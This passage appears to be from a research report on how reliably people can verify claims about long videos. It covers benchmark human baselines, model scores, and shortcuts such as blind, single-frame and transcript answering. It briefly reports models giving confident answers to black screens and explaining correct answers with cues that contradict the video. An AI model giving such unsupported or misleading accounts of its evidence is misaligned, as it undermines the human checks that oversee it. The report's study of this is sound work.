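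Over longer periods, the direction of the error varies. *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* describes a study of about 24,500 people, who tended to overestimate intervals under 15 minutes and underestimate those from 15 to 90 minutes. It also describes gamers who overestimated their playing time at 12, 35 and 58 minutes. *An Ecological Approach to Prospective and Retrospective Timing of Long Durations* found that estimates were 23% higher on average when people knew beforehand that they would have to estimate the time.

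These biases are hard to correct because individual estimates also vary widely. Droit-Volet, Monceau and colleagues (2018), in *The explicit judgment of long durations of several minutes in everyday life*, found that the spread of estimates grew in proportion to the interval, from 2 minutes up to 32. If the typical error were 20%, it would be under a minute for a four-minute visit but six minutes for a half-hour one. A rater with a video player can avoid these errors by reading the start and end times off the timeline, so the findings matter mainly for raters who watch a video through and then judge "about ten minutes" from memory.

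### One sentence, several claims

A single sentence in a summary often contains several kinds of claim. Consider "Before the alarm sounded, three customers came in and one of them spent four minutes at the counter, and nobody opened the till during the hour." A rater has to check at least five things:

1. An alarm sounded (existence).
2. At least three customers came in before it (count and order).
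3. No fourth customer came in before it (absence).
4. One of the three spent four minutes at the counter before it (duration and order).
5. Nobody opened the till during the hour (absence).

If the sentence is true and the alarm sounded once, at a random time, the rater can check the first four points by watching until the alarm, which takes 30 minutes on average. Checking the fifth point, made in the sentence's last seven words, takes the full hour.

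One viewing can cover all five points, but the rater has to keep them all in mind. In Sigurdsson and colleagues' experiment, recall dropped sharply when workers had to answer more than about five to seven questions per viewing. Errors also accumulate across points. If a rater judges each point correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five judgements are correct only 59% of the time.

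The viewing time also depends on what the rater has to report. A rater who gives one verdict on the whole sentence can stop at the first false part. If a fourth customer walks in at minute 10 and no alarm has sounded yet, the sentence is false whether or not one sounds later, and the rater can stop there. A rater who must also say whether the claim about the till is false may have to watch the remaining 50 minutes.

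## How accurate are people when they can watch everything?

A rater who has the whole video and enough time can still get a claim wrong. Benchmarks' human baselines are the best available measure of how often this happens. On six sets of questions about long videos, human accuracy ranges from 80.7% to 99.6%. Much of that spread probably comes from how researchers chose the questions and ran the tests. Some of them published very little about the people they tested.

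### The published baselines

HourVideo supplies one of the six baselines and VideoOdyssey two, one for VideoOdyssey-V and one for VideoOdyssey-AV, whose questions require both picture and sound.

The other three come from researchers newer to this field. *Perception Test 2024* (Heyward, Carreira and colleagues, 2024) introduced 1h-walk VQA, which has 70 questions about ten videos that people filmed while walking around cities. *LVBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,549 questions about 103 YouTube videos, including sports matches, documentaries and cartoons. *VideoMemBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arranges 2,476 questions about 326 videos into conversations, so many questions depend on an earlier one.

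In the table, a dash means that the main account of the test doesn't give the detail.

| Benchmark | Video length | People | Questions answered | Who they were | Could they pause and rewatch? | Time recorded? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HourVideo | 48 minutes on average | 3 | 213 | Experts who had not annotated the same videos | – | – | 85.0% |
| 1h-walk | An hour or more | 10 per question | 27 each | Participants without special training | – | 3 h 50 min per person on average | 99.64% |
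| VideoOdyssey-V | 109 minutes on average | – | – | – | – | No | 84.4% |
| VideoOdyssey-AV | 109 minutes on average | – | – | – | – | No | 80.7% |
| LVBench | 68 minutes on average | – | – | – | – | – | 94.4% |
| VideoMemBench | Up to 23.5 hours | 20, two per conversation | All 2,476, twice | Annotators, where possible new to the conversation | Saw still frames only | – | 88.1% |

None of these accounts confirms that people watched every video from start to end, and in VideoMemBench they couldn't. In VideoOdyssey, He and colleagues list the missing times as a limitation and add that they could have revealed how people search through a video, which suggests that their evaluators were free to jump around. So in five of the six baselines, people had the video available, but how much of it they watched is unknown.

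### HourVideo's small sample

Chandrasegaran and colleagues gave their experts 14 videos, totaling 11.2 hours, of everyday activities such as cooking, gardening and construction. To limit cost, they used a small sample of 213 questions, less than 2% of the benchmark.

If each question counts once, 85.0% means 181 right answers and 32 wrong ones. With so few questions, chance could move the result by about 5 percentage points in either direction, so the experts' accuracy on the full benchmark might be between 80% and 90%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than that because there are about 15 questions per video, and one confusing video can cause several errors.

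### Nearly perfect scores on city walks

On 1h-walk, by contrast, ten people answered each five-option question, and they were right 99.64% of the time, or about one error in 280 answers. Each person took an average of 3 hours and 50 minutes to answer a batch of 27 questions.

Heyward and colleagues don't report how many hours of footage a batch covered, but the size of the benchmark allows a rough estimate. There are seven questions per video on average, so a batch of complete videos would cover about four videos, or at least four hours of footage. If the batches came only from the test portion, which has 59 questions about seven videos, each would cover a little over three videos. A batch drawn at random from all 70 questions would probably involve nearly all ten videos, or at least about ten hours.

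The average time is close to the length of three or four videos, so people probably worked through whole videos and watched each about once, which would have left little time for rewatching. If the questions were mixed, people must have skipped most of the footage or played it much faster than normal.

Some of the questions seem to require watching the whole video, such as how many dogs the walker encountered or how many times the walker passed an H&M store. Others give a time, like the question about a traffic light's countdown at around 47:00, so a person can go straight to that point.

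The result shows that people can count and compare events across an hour with almost no mistakes, at least under favorable conditions. The low error rate may be partly due to how the researchers made the answer key. For some questions, raters first marked every segment showing a particular event, such as the walker crossing a bridge, and the researchers then wrote questions from the marked times. Working from such a list makes a question writer less likely to miss a repeated event. The researchers also selected the questions by hand, and there were only 70. Even if people had made no errors, up to about 4% of similar questions could still be ones that people usually get wrong.

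### Accuracy and evidence length in VideoOdyssey

Of these groups, only He and colleagues report human accuracy by the length of the evidence. On VideoOdyssey-V, people were right 90.7% of the time when the continuous certificate was under half a minute, but 74.5% when it was over an hour. On VideoOdyssey-AV, accuracy fell from about 83% to 71.1%.

It would be easy to conclude that people lose track as the evidence gets longer, but He and colleagues warn against blaming length alone. Their results for different types of question in VideoOdyssey-V support the warning:

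| Type of question | Human accuracy | Average continuous certificate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Locating times | 96.4% | 17.1 |
| Summarizing | 94.0% | 11.9 |
| Describing a scene | 93.9% | 1.3 |
| Ordering events | 90.8% | 32.3 |
| Recognizing actions | 86.7% | 5.4 |
| Recognizing objects | 82.1% | 12.2 |
| Inferring intentions | 80.9% | 5.9 |
| Counting | 74.3% | 31.4 |

Ordering and counting questions have almost equally long certificates, yet people's accuracy on them differs by more than 16 points. People also did worse on questions about intentions, where the evidence averages about 6 minutes, than on ordering questions, where it averages 32. The drop in accuracy on the longest certificates could come partly from a larger share of counting questions among them. People would be expected to score about 74% on counting questions alone, almost exactly what they scored on certificates over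 an hour. Separating the effects of length and question type would take human scores for each type of question within each length range, which He and colleagues don't publish.

In VideoOdyssey-V, reviewers corrected between 1.0% and 2.6% of the annotators' answers in every length range, and the rate was no higher for long certificates than for short ones. The annotators had been free to move around the video and rewatch any part of it. Their answers were corrected far less often than the evaluators' answers were wrong, although reviewers may have missed some errors. This suggests that much of the evaluators' difficulty was in finding the right footage and noticing what mattered, rather than in interpreting the footage once it had been found.

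The 96.4% for locating times overstates how well people can find events on their own, because the answer options contain times. One question is when a flamingo first and last appears, and each of the four options gives a pair of timestamps. Someone who can jump around the video can check those moments instead of searching for the flamingo.

The researchers also tested people on VideoOdyssey-AV with only the picture or only the sound. People scored 32.4% with the picture alone and 33.3% with the sound alone, when guessing would give 25%. After allowing for guesses, they knew the answer to about one question in ten. The 80.7% score with both therefore reflects what people saw and heard together, and the wording of the questions gave little away. A rater checking claims of this kind with the sound off would do little better than guessing.

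### Answering from still frames

In VideoMemBench, people saw only 128 still frames with time stamps, the same input as the models. That is one frame every 28 seconds for an hour-long video and one every 11 minutes for the longest video. Hu and colleagues had two annotators answer each conversation independently.

They still answered 88.1% of the questions correctly. Most of the questions must therefore concern things that stay visible for a while or can be inferred from things that do, because a shove or a nod between two frames would not be seen. People would probably have scored higher with the full video, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

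The human score that Hu and colleagues compare with the models' overall scores is 86.1%, the average of three accuracies:

- 88.1% on all questions
- 86.0% on questions that refer back to a scene from an earlier question
- 84.2% on questions that build on an earlier answer

For the last group, people got credit only if the earlier answers in the chain were also right. For example, one question in a conversation about an animated film is what kind of animal a suspect is, and a later one is whether an animal that two characters meet is that suspect.

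If errors were independent, a person who is right 88.1% of the time would get two answers in a row right only 78% of the time. The annotators did better than that, even though a chain can contain more than two answers. Apparently, either someone who has correctly identified the suspect is likely to get the follow-up right too, or these questions were easier than average. The earlier multiplication for a sentence with five claims may therefore underestimate accuracy when the claims are about the same person or object.

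### Why the baselines are hard to compare

Even within one benchmark, accuracy varies with the kind of video. In LVBench, people were right 98.4% of the time on lifestyle videos but 87.4% on recordings of events such as ceremonies and festivals. Wang and colleagues left audio out of LVBench and required all the critical information to be visible, which removes a source of difficulty that VideoOdyssey-AV includes by design.

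The number of options matters less than one might expect, since the baselines keep the same order after the earlier allowance for blind guessing. They then correspond to knowing 99.5% of the answers in 1h-walk, 93% in LVBench, 81% in HourVideo, 79% in VideoOdyssey-V and 74% in VideoOdyssey-AV. VideoMemBench can't be converted because it mixes multiple-choice, yes-or-no and open questions. The bigger advantage of multiple choice over judging a single claim is that people can rule options out.

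Errors in an answer key can raise human scores as well as lower them. If 5% of a key is wrong, a person who makes no mistakes scores 95%, while a person who makes the same mistakes as the key's author scores 100%. The risk of shared mistakes is greatest when the same group writes the key and takes the test. For *HumanVBench* (2024), a benchmark about people in videos, two full-time annotators and two graduate-level volunteers helped both build and evaluate the benchmark. When the annotators' answers still conflicted after a second check, the two main annotators discussed the question and agreed on the answer for the key. HourVideo reduces this risk by not assigning experts videos they had already annotated, but people with similar training may still overlook the same things.

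Many benchmark builders also discard questions on which people disagree. *Q-Bench-Video* (2024), which is about the visual quality of videos, kept only the 85.1% of items on which all four raters agreed. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about social situations, kept only questions approved by all five researchers who reviewed them. VideoOdyssey's reviewers removed questions that they couldn't make objective and clear.

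Keeping only the questions that several people all answer correctly is a sensible way to get a reliable answer key, but it raises human scores. Suppose each person has a 98% chance of being right on 80 of 100 candidate questions and a 60% chance on the other 20. A typical person would score 90.4%. If the builders keep only the questions that four people all answer correctly, they will keep about 74 of the easier questions but fewer than 3 of the harder ones. A fifth person would then be expected to score 96.7% on the remaining questions, even though people are no better at the task.

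A rater checking a model's account of a video has to judge every claim, including ambiguous ones that a benchmark builder would probably have dropped. If the model writes that a customer "hesitated" at the door, for example, the rater has to decide what counts as hesitating. Human accuracy is therefore likely to be lower on ordinary claims than on benchmark questions of otherwise similar difficulty.

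### Model scores beside the baselines

The next table gives the highest model score in the benchmark builders' own reports. For VideoMemBench, it uses accuracy on all questions.

| Benchmark | People | Best model | Which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HourVideo | 85.0% | 37.3% | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) |
| LVBench | 94.4% | 67.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
| 1h-walk | 99.6% | 78.0% | System using Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
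| VideoOdyssey-V | 84.4% | 56.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
| VideoOdyssey-AV | 80.7% | 46.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
| VideoMemBench | 88.1% | 52.3% | Claude Opus 5 (2026) |

The first three model scores are too old to show how far behind people current models are. *Perception Test 2025* (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on 1h-walk rose from 44.1% in 2024 to 78.0% a year later, or from 26 to 46 correct answers on the 59 test questions. The winning system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe short segments and then reasoned over the descriptions.

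VideoMemBench has the most recent scores, with Kimi K3, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each answering between 50.0% and 50.5% of the questions correctly. People and models saw the same 128 frames, so a difference in input can't explain the gap of nearly 36 points between people and Claude Opus 5.

Part of the gap in VideoOdyssey may come from how few frames the models received. The commercial models got 128 frames per video in VideoOdyssey-V, about one every 51 seconds, and 64 in VideoOdyssey-AV, about one every 102 seconds. Even at the higher rate, a model will miss many brief events. But more frames don't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.1% on VideoOdyssey-V with 64 frames and 50.4% with 128.

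The human lead also depends on the length of the evidence. On VideoOdyssey-V, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 47.1% for certificates under half a minute and 50.4% for those over an hour, while human accuracy fell by 16 points, so the lead shrank from about 44 points to 24. If other models follow the same pattern, they will catch up with people first on questions with widely spread evidence, where human checks are also least reliable.

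### Checking a model that is nearly as accurate as people

When a model scores far below the human baseline, a rater who disagrees with it is usually right, but this stops being true as the model improves. Suppose a model makes 1,000 true-or-false claims and a rater judges each one correctly 85% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, with mistakes unrelated to the model's.

| Model's accuracy | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Rejections that are right |
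|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 383 of 450 | 83 of 550 | 82% |
| 85% | 128 of 150 | 128 of 850 | 50% |
| 95% | 43 of 50 | 143 of 950 | 23% |

The rater is equally skilled in all three rows. But more than three quarters of the rejections of the most accurate model's claims are mistakes, because that model makes so few false claims. If developers used those rejections as training data, they would mostly penalize the model for correct claims.

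The rater's approvals are still useful. In the last row, the rater accepts about 815 claims, and more than 99% of them are true, compared with 95% before the check. A rater who is less accurate than the model can therefore help filter its claims, as long as someone rechecks each rejected claim. The benefit is smaller if the rater and the model tend to miss the same things, such as a brief event in a crowded scene.

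A human baseline usually measures people working alone, so it isn't the limit of what people can check. If three raters with independent errors are each right 85% of the time, their majority verdict is right 94% of the time. In practice, their errors won't be fully independent, and three raters have to watch three times as much footage. The low correction rates for VideoOdyssey's annotators suggest that time stamps and a second look at disputed moments would also help. A model that scores above a baseline has outperformed individuals under particular test conditions, but a careful group with more time might still catch its mistakes.

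The benchmark also becomes less informative at that point, because errors in the answer key distort models' scores as well as people's. Someone has to check the footage for each remaining disagreement to find out whether the model or the key is wrong.

A correct answer may come with a false account of the evidence. In PsycheMME, 17 models explained their answers, and another model compared the explanations with cues that the benchmark's builders had marked. The models gave 569 correct answers to questions about whether and when to step into a social situation, but in 283 of these cases the marked cues contradicted the explanation or supported it only weakly. In one example, Gemini chose the right response but justified it with cues from the wrong part of the video. A rater who had to approve the explanation as well would need to reject that answer, even though a test that marks only the chosen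 option would count it as correct.

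## Do the test questions require watching the video?

The right answer to a question about a video is sometimes easy to guess. Guessing is one kind of shortcut, a way to answer correctly without the video evidence the question was meant to test. When a benchmark allows many shortcuts, high scores from models or people are weak evidence that they can follow a long video.

### Three shortcuts and their tests

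Suppose a question about a cooking video is "What does the cook do after chopping the onions?", and the options are frying them, throwing them away, putting on a coat and washing the floor. Most people would choose frying without seeing the video. A still image of onions in a pan would make them more confident, even though it wouldn't show what the cook did right after chopping. A transcript in which the cook says "Now these go into the pan" would also help.

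Researchers test for each shortcut by limiting what the model or person receives. In a blind test, they give only the question and its options. In a single-frame test, they add one still image. In a transcript test, they add subtitles or transcribed speech but no picture. They then compare the result with chance level, *c*, and with accuracy on the full video. The share of the gain over chance that survives is

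(restricted accuracy − *c*) / (full accuracy − *c*).

A share of 0 means that answering from the restricted input was no better than random guessing, and a share of 1 means that the rest of the video did not improve the answers.

### Answering from the question and options

*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) reports a blind test of Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, on six benchmarks. The model kept about half its accuracy on average, but random guessing would account for much of that. The last column of the table shows the results of the formula above.

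| Benchmark | Chance | Blind | Full video | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 45% |
| Q-Bench-Video | 37.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 32% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 30% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 26% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 25% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 12% |

The footage clearly matters in LVBench, where it more than doubled the model's accuracy. EgoSchema did worst. Mangalam and colleagues had selected its questions for long certificates, but a question with a long certificate can still be easy to guess.

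Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, report that models can answer 40–60% of the questions in three popular benchmarks from text alone. They describe four common types of such question:

- The wording gives the answer away. A cookie probably becomes "more colorful" after someone decorates it.
- General knowledge is enough. A person descending a cliff probably relies on a rope.
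- The other options are absurd. A cook pours oil into the wok, not into the sink or onto the floor.
- The answer is a typical scene. Asked what a cat is doing, a model imagines a cat grooming itself and happens to be right.

The 40–60% includes lucky guesses. On Video-MME, blind accuracy ranged from 45.2% for GPT-5-mini to 58.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and random guessing gives 25%. If we correct for guessing as before, the models could work out about 27% to 44% of the answers without the video. That is still a lot for a benchmark whose builders had tried to remove questions that could be answered that way.

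An uneven answer key can also make questions easier to answer without the video. *Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) examined 200 questions from the MVBench benchmark about how many times an action happens. The correct answer was "3" for 90 of them. Without the video, GPT-4o answered "3" 88 times and scored 44.0%, close to the 46.5% of the best model that had the video. A high score on such a set isn't good evidence that a model or person can count events.

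### Answering from one frame

Researchers knew by 2022 that some video questions could be answered without the video, or from a single frame. Piercy and colleagues list *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, which Buch and colleagues published that year, among the audits that showed this. Lei, Berg and Bansal found a similar single-frame bias across several benchmarks at about the same time.

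*VideoEval-Pro* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer more than half of Video-MME's questions from one random frame. The frame may have contributed little, because GPT-4o scored 47.0% on the same benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' blind test. A single-frame score should therefore be compared with the blind score rather than with chance.

In NExT-QA, a set of questions about clips averaging 44 seconds, one frame helps much more. Cores and colleagues report that the model Tarsier-34B scored 47.6% without the video, 71.3% with one random frame and 79.0% with the video. Shuffling the frames lowered its score by only half a point.

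In *TempCore*, Ok and Lee (2025) tested whether the choice of frames affects a model's answers. They used an image-matching program to rank each video's frames by relevance to the question and its correct answer. Eight small models then answered each question twice, once from the 32 most relevant frames and once from the 32 least relevant. Ok and Lee counted a question as sensitive to the choice of frames if at least two more models answered it correctly with the most relevant frames than with the least relevant. The models also answered with a gray image in place of the video, to identify questions that could be answered without seeing it.

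Ok and Lee found that only 5.5% to 31% of the questions in six benchmarks needed both a picture and the right frames. In Video-MME, 1,673 of 2,625 questions showed little difference between the two sets of frames, but the models answered only 44.2% of these correctly from evenly spaced frames. Many questions probably looked insensitive to the choice of frames because the models got them wrong either way. The share of questions that need particular moments is therefore likely to be higher than these figures, especially for a person who can find and understand those moments.

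### Answering from a transcript

Subtitles can be almost as useful to a model as the picture. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 2,232 Video-MME questions about videos with subtitles. The model answered 61.56% correctly from the transcript alone and 63.13% from 256 low-resolution frames without subtitles.

Some of the transcript score comes from guessing. On 468 other Video-MME questions, about videos without subtitles, the model scored 30.56% from the question and options alone. If it would score about the same on the main set without the transcript, the transcript added roughly 31 points.

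With both the frames and the words, the model reached 73.12%, about ten points more than with frames alone, so the near tie doesn't mean that the two contain the same evidence. A person would probably get more from the frames than a small model does, which means we can't use this comparison to judge how much people need them.

Transcripts are less helpful when questions have no answer options. *SF20K Competition 2025* (2026) reports that models answering open questions about films scored 27.8% from subtitles alone, 20.8% from pictures alone and 30.7% from both, while people scored 91.7%. GPT-5-mini scored 14.7% in the blind test.

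### An audit of 115 benchmarks

The largest audit is *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It counted 605 video benchmarks from the past five years and tested 115 that were in English, used multiple choice and didn't require sound. For most of these, it sampled 300 questions. The baseline was the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash, usually with 32 frames. The researchers then tried a series of shortcuts, each allowing more information than the last. A benchmark "broke" at the first step where a shortcut came within five percentage points of the baseline.

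| What the shortcut used | Benchmarks that broke here |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| Other questions from the same benchmark | 5 |
| One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Frames in random order, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| No tested shortcut was enough | 38 |

Thirty-five benchmarks failed blind tests, in which the model saw no frames. Among the 78 benchmarks with complete tests at the next step, one frame was enough on only 8, and it beat the blind score by a median of 3.3 points. Captions came within five points of the score with video on 23, but they are an unusual shortcut because they describe what is in the footage.

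A benchmark can break because it is too hard for Gemini, even if its questions aren't easy to guess. If Gemini scores only four points above chance with the video, random guessing is already within five points, so the benchmark breaks at the first step. Song and colleagues note that breaks from the options alone were most common where accuracy was near chance. Thirty-two frames are also few for a long video. On 18 of the 30 benchmarks whose videos averaged at least five minutes, accuracy rose by five points or more when the model got more frames. The audit therefore shows where shortcuts do about as well as a model that sees only part of the video. A person who watches all of it might do much better than either.

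Of the benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, 34% failed before any video frame was shown, compared with 19% of older ones. Song and colleagues suggest that newer benchmarks may do worse because language models were used to write their questions and answers.

In *DementiaCare-Bench*, Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in their own questions, which a language model wrote about training videos for dementia caregivers. They intended 77.7% of the questions to require frames in the correct order, but only 34.8% did. GPT-4o could answer 49.8% without any frames. The language model had worked from a written record based largely on the transcripts, and questions written from a description of events can often be answered from general knowledge about such events.

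### Removing the options

Multiple-choice questions are harder to guess when the answer options are removed. Ma and colleagues started with 5,562 multiple-choice questions from four long-video benchmarks and turned suitable ones into questions with short free answers. They kept 1,289 questions, on videos that average 38 minutes. Models scored more than 25 percentage points lower without the options, and only about 10% when they were shown a single frame.

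Not all of such a drop comes from losing the chance to guess among the options. The score also depends on the marker, usually another model, which decides whether a free answer matches the key. Piercy and colleagues found that Gemini's accuracy on EgoSchema fell from 80.6% with options to 22.6% or 30.2% without them, depending on which model marked the answers. When a model instead matched each free answer to the nearest option, accuracy was 73.9%. EgoSchema's answers are long descriptions, so a reasonable answer can easily differ from the key in its details.

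Removing the options made more of a difference on LVBench, where accuracy fell from 84.1% to between 56.0% and 63.8%. Matching answers to options raised it only to 67.7%. Piercy and colleagues also tested AI systems that search a video step by step, and revealed the options only after the systems had finished searching. Accuracy was within 3.4 points of that achieved when the systems had the options from the start, so the options mostly helped them choose an answer rather than find the footage.

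Open questions can still be guessable without watching the video. Cores and colleagues give the example of asking which hand a person wears a watch on. "Left" is a good guess because people usually wear watches on the left.

### Discarding questions that a blind model can answer

The obvious remedy is to remove every question that a model answers correctly without seeing the video. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to filter a training set of 263,071 questions about images and videos in this way, and kept 181,710 (69.1%). A model trained on the smaller set scored up to 6.2 points higher than one trained on the full set.

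Discarding every question that a model answers correctly without the video also removes good questions that the model guessed by luck. Suppose that in a benchmark of 1,000 four-option questions, 300 can be answered from the text and 700 require the video. A model without the video answers the 300 correctly and guesses another 175 correctly. Discarding all 475 removes a quarter of the good questions. That matters little in a large training set, but it wastes a lot of work in a benchmark where people have spent hours writing and checking each batch.

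The filter also leaves a larger share of questions with surprising answers, because a good blind model is most likely to be right when the video shows what usually happens. If the filtering model chose "frying" and the question survived, the answer key must list a different answer. A test taker who can predict the model's choice can therefore rule it out, which raises the chance of guessing a four-option question correctly from 25% to 33%.

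Questions with wrong answer keys are also more likely to remain after filtering, because a sensible guess rarely matches a wrong key. In the example above, if 5% of the keys were wrong before filtering and the errors were spread evenly, about 8% would be wrong afterward.

Repeating the test makes lucky guesses less likely to affect the result. Sheikholeslami and colleagues ran each condition five times with the options in a different order, and counted a question as answerable only if the model was right every time. With four options, five independent random guesses are all right about once in a thousand tries. But a model that favours the most plausible option will choose it repeatedly, and if that option is correct, the question still looks as if it can be answered without watching. Ma and colleagues used a different safeguard, discarding a question as too easy only if a model given one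 frame got it right both with and without the options.

A filter also gets out of date, because a question that today's blind model gets wrong may be easy for next year's, which will have more general knowledge and be better at ruling out options. Authors can instead write questions that are harder to guess. For *LongVideoBench*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) had annotators describe a particular moment in each question and then ask about a detail of it. One question describes a woman in a red top coming down from a hill with tall rocks, and asks what has changed about her backpack. The options include a dark red, a white and a dark blue jacket hanging on it, and general knowledge doesn't help in choosing between them.

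These referring questions reduced the problem but did not remove it. GPT-4o scored 41.7% from a single frame and 58.0% from 16 frames, while guessing would score 20% to 25%. The questions also make human checking easier, because a rater knows from the description what to look for. But they take a lot of work to write. Annotators had to watch each video in full first, and reviewers found problems in 20% of the annotations.

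Asking the same question about two videos is a more reliable way to make watching necessary. Many of Sheikholeslami and colleagues' source videos show an incident twice, once with a poor response from the caregiver and once with a good one. The question "Did the caregiver respond appropriately?" therefore has a different answer for each clip. Anyone who relies on the text alone will give the same answer both times and be wrong once.

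### How often people guess correctly

There is much less evidence about people. Lei, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *TVQA*, tested different groups of workers on five-option questions about 60- to 90-second clips from six television shows:

| What people received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and options only | 32.61% |
| Plus video without subtitles | 61.96% |
| Plus subtitles without video | 73.03% |
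| Plus both | 89.41% |

People scored 32.61% in the blind test, where chance was 20%, and Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to what people already knew about the shows. This knowledge inflates the human baseline only slightly. If people would have guessed 32.61% of the answers anyway, their score with the clip implies that they learned about 84% of the remaining answers from it, compared with 87% if they would have guessed at random.

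Models may be better than people at guessing answers from the wording. *TVQA* doesn't compare the two in its blind test, but *A dataset and exploration of models for understanding video data* (2016) compares them on filling in a missing word in a sentence. The sentences came from professional film descriptions for blind viewers. A model trained on such descriptions beat people who saw only the text, probably because it had learned the describers' style. A blind test with a model can therefore flag questions that few people could guess.

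No one seems to have published scores for people answering questions about hour-long videos from the question alone. The closest result for long videos is from VideoOdyssey-AV, where people did only slightly better than chance when given only the picture or only the sound.

People also behave differently when they can decline to answer. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) showed five students black screens with questions about the order of cooking steps. One option was that the video didn't provide the answer, and the students chose it every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it only 9.3% of the time and otherwise usually gave the answer that a normal recipe would suggest. Lei and colleagues' workers had no such option, so their 32.61% includes guesses they might not have been willing to defend. Raters should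 therefore have a "can't tell" button.

### Why a correct guess isn't a check

A rater who accepts a claim because it sounds likely is doing what a blind model does, and can still look accurate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true. A rater who accepts all of them without watching is right 90% of the time but catches none of the 100 false claims. Another rater, who watches and judges both true and false claims correctly 85% of the time, has lower overall accuracy but catches 85 false claims. Anyone measuring accuracy should therefore report separately how many false claims the raters reject.

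The false claims in such a test have to be as plausible as the true ones, or a rater can reject them without watching. Researchers can check this by showing some raters the claims without the video. They could also apply the paired-clip idea by using the same claim for two recordings, one where it is true and one where it is false. Raters who judge only by plausibility would then be right half the time.

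Even people who have the footage sometimes accept plausible errors. Sethuraman and colleagues paired first-person videos with false claims, each attributed to a video expert. People rejected 89.6% of the claims. They did better when a claim reversed the order of events (96.2%) than when it substituted a similar action, such as "mincing" for "slicing" (80.0%). In another test, the researchers cut an action out of each video. People scored 78% on summarizing the rest without adding anything they hadn't seen. Some apparently filled in the missing step because they knew how such activities usually go.

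One way to limit this is to have raters answer before they see the claim. Piercy and colleagues had 34 annotators recheck LVBench this way. For each question, an annotator wrote an answer and cited the part of the video that supported it before seeing the existing answer key. After dropping 19 unanswerable questions, they changed the correct answer for 313 of the remaining 1,530. In 94 cases the new answer was another of the original options, and in the other 219 it was an option the annotators had reworded.

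The 94 cases also help explain LVBench's human baseline of 94.4%. If those corrections are right, a person who chose the best option every time would have scored about 94% against the old answer key. Human mistakes may therefore account for little of the gap between the baseline and 100%.

### When a transcript is enough

For a rater who only needs to know whether a claim is true, a transcript is legitimate evidence as long as it settles the claim, even though a benchmark builder who wants to test vision has good reason to count subtitles as a shortcut. Transcripts are also quick to read. Dong and colleagues measured the average Video-MME transcript at about 3,000 tokens (word pieces), which is perhaps 2,300 words and takes about ten minutes to read.

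A rater can use a transcript to check what people said, as with the draft police report, but often not what they did. If someone on a recording says "I've locked the door", the transcript supports the claim that they said so, but a rater has to look at the door in the video to check whether they locked it.

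## What do people miss when they skim?

When a transcript doesn't settle a claim, the rater has to look at the footage, often without time to play all of it. The rater can speed up the video, scrub through it, or look through a grid of thumbnails. Faster playback still shows every moment, though for less time. Scrubbing and thumbnails leave out most of the footage, so a rater can miss an event because it never appeared on the screen.

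### Three-minute clips under time limits

Mangalam and colleagues tested people on EgoSchema's three-minute clips under five conditions. Guessing would score 20%.

| Condition | Questions (approximate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under one minute | 100 | 67.0% |
| Under three minutes | 100 | 68.0% |
| One frame per second | 100 | 67.2% |
| No constraint | 180 | 75.0% |
| Video first, then the question, no rewatching | 100 | 76.2% |

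One minute is enough to play a third of the three-minute clip at normal speed or all of it at triple speed, but reading the question and options takes up some of that time. For the same reason, even three minutes isn't quite enough to play the whole clip at normal speed. Mangalam and colleagues don't report whether people sped up, jumped around or stopped early, so we can't tell from the scores which way of skimming works best.

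Chance could move a score by about 9 percentage points in either direction with 100 questions, and by about 6 with 180, so no single time limit differs clearly from the unconstrained condition. Combining conditions gives better evidence. The three restricted conditions average 67.4% and the other two 75.4%, a gap of 8 points with a margin of error of about 7. Skimming therefore probably lowered accuracy, by between 1 and 15 points. This range assumes that all the answers were independent, which they weren't if the same people or clips appeared in several conditions.

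The smaller differences in score don't support any conclusion. Mangalam and colleagues suggest that people who watched the video before reading the question may have concentrated better on it, but that group scored only 1.2 points higher than people with no constraint.

Skimming would probably do more harm with most other claims than with EgoSchema's questions. The median EgoSchema question has a certificate (the footage a person needs to see to verify the answer) of about 100 seconds in a 180-second clip, so a glance at almost any part of the video is likely to show something relevant. A person who has caught only the general activity can also often pick the best of five options, but couldn't say whether someone briefly put down a knife.

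There is less evidence on faster playback. The 2016 crowd study played all its clips at double speed, so it has no normal-speed group for comparison. At that speed, an event lasting half a second is on screen for a quarter of a second.

### The chance of catching an event

For thumbnails, we can calculate the chance that an event appears at all. Suppose a rater sees one frame every *g* seconds, and the evidence for an event stays visible for *d* seconds, starting at a random moment. The probability that at least one frame shows it is

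*P* = *d*/*g*, up to a maximum of 1.

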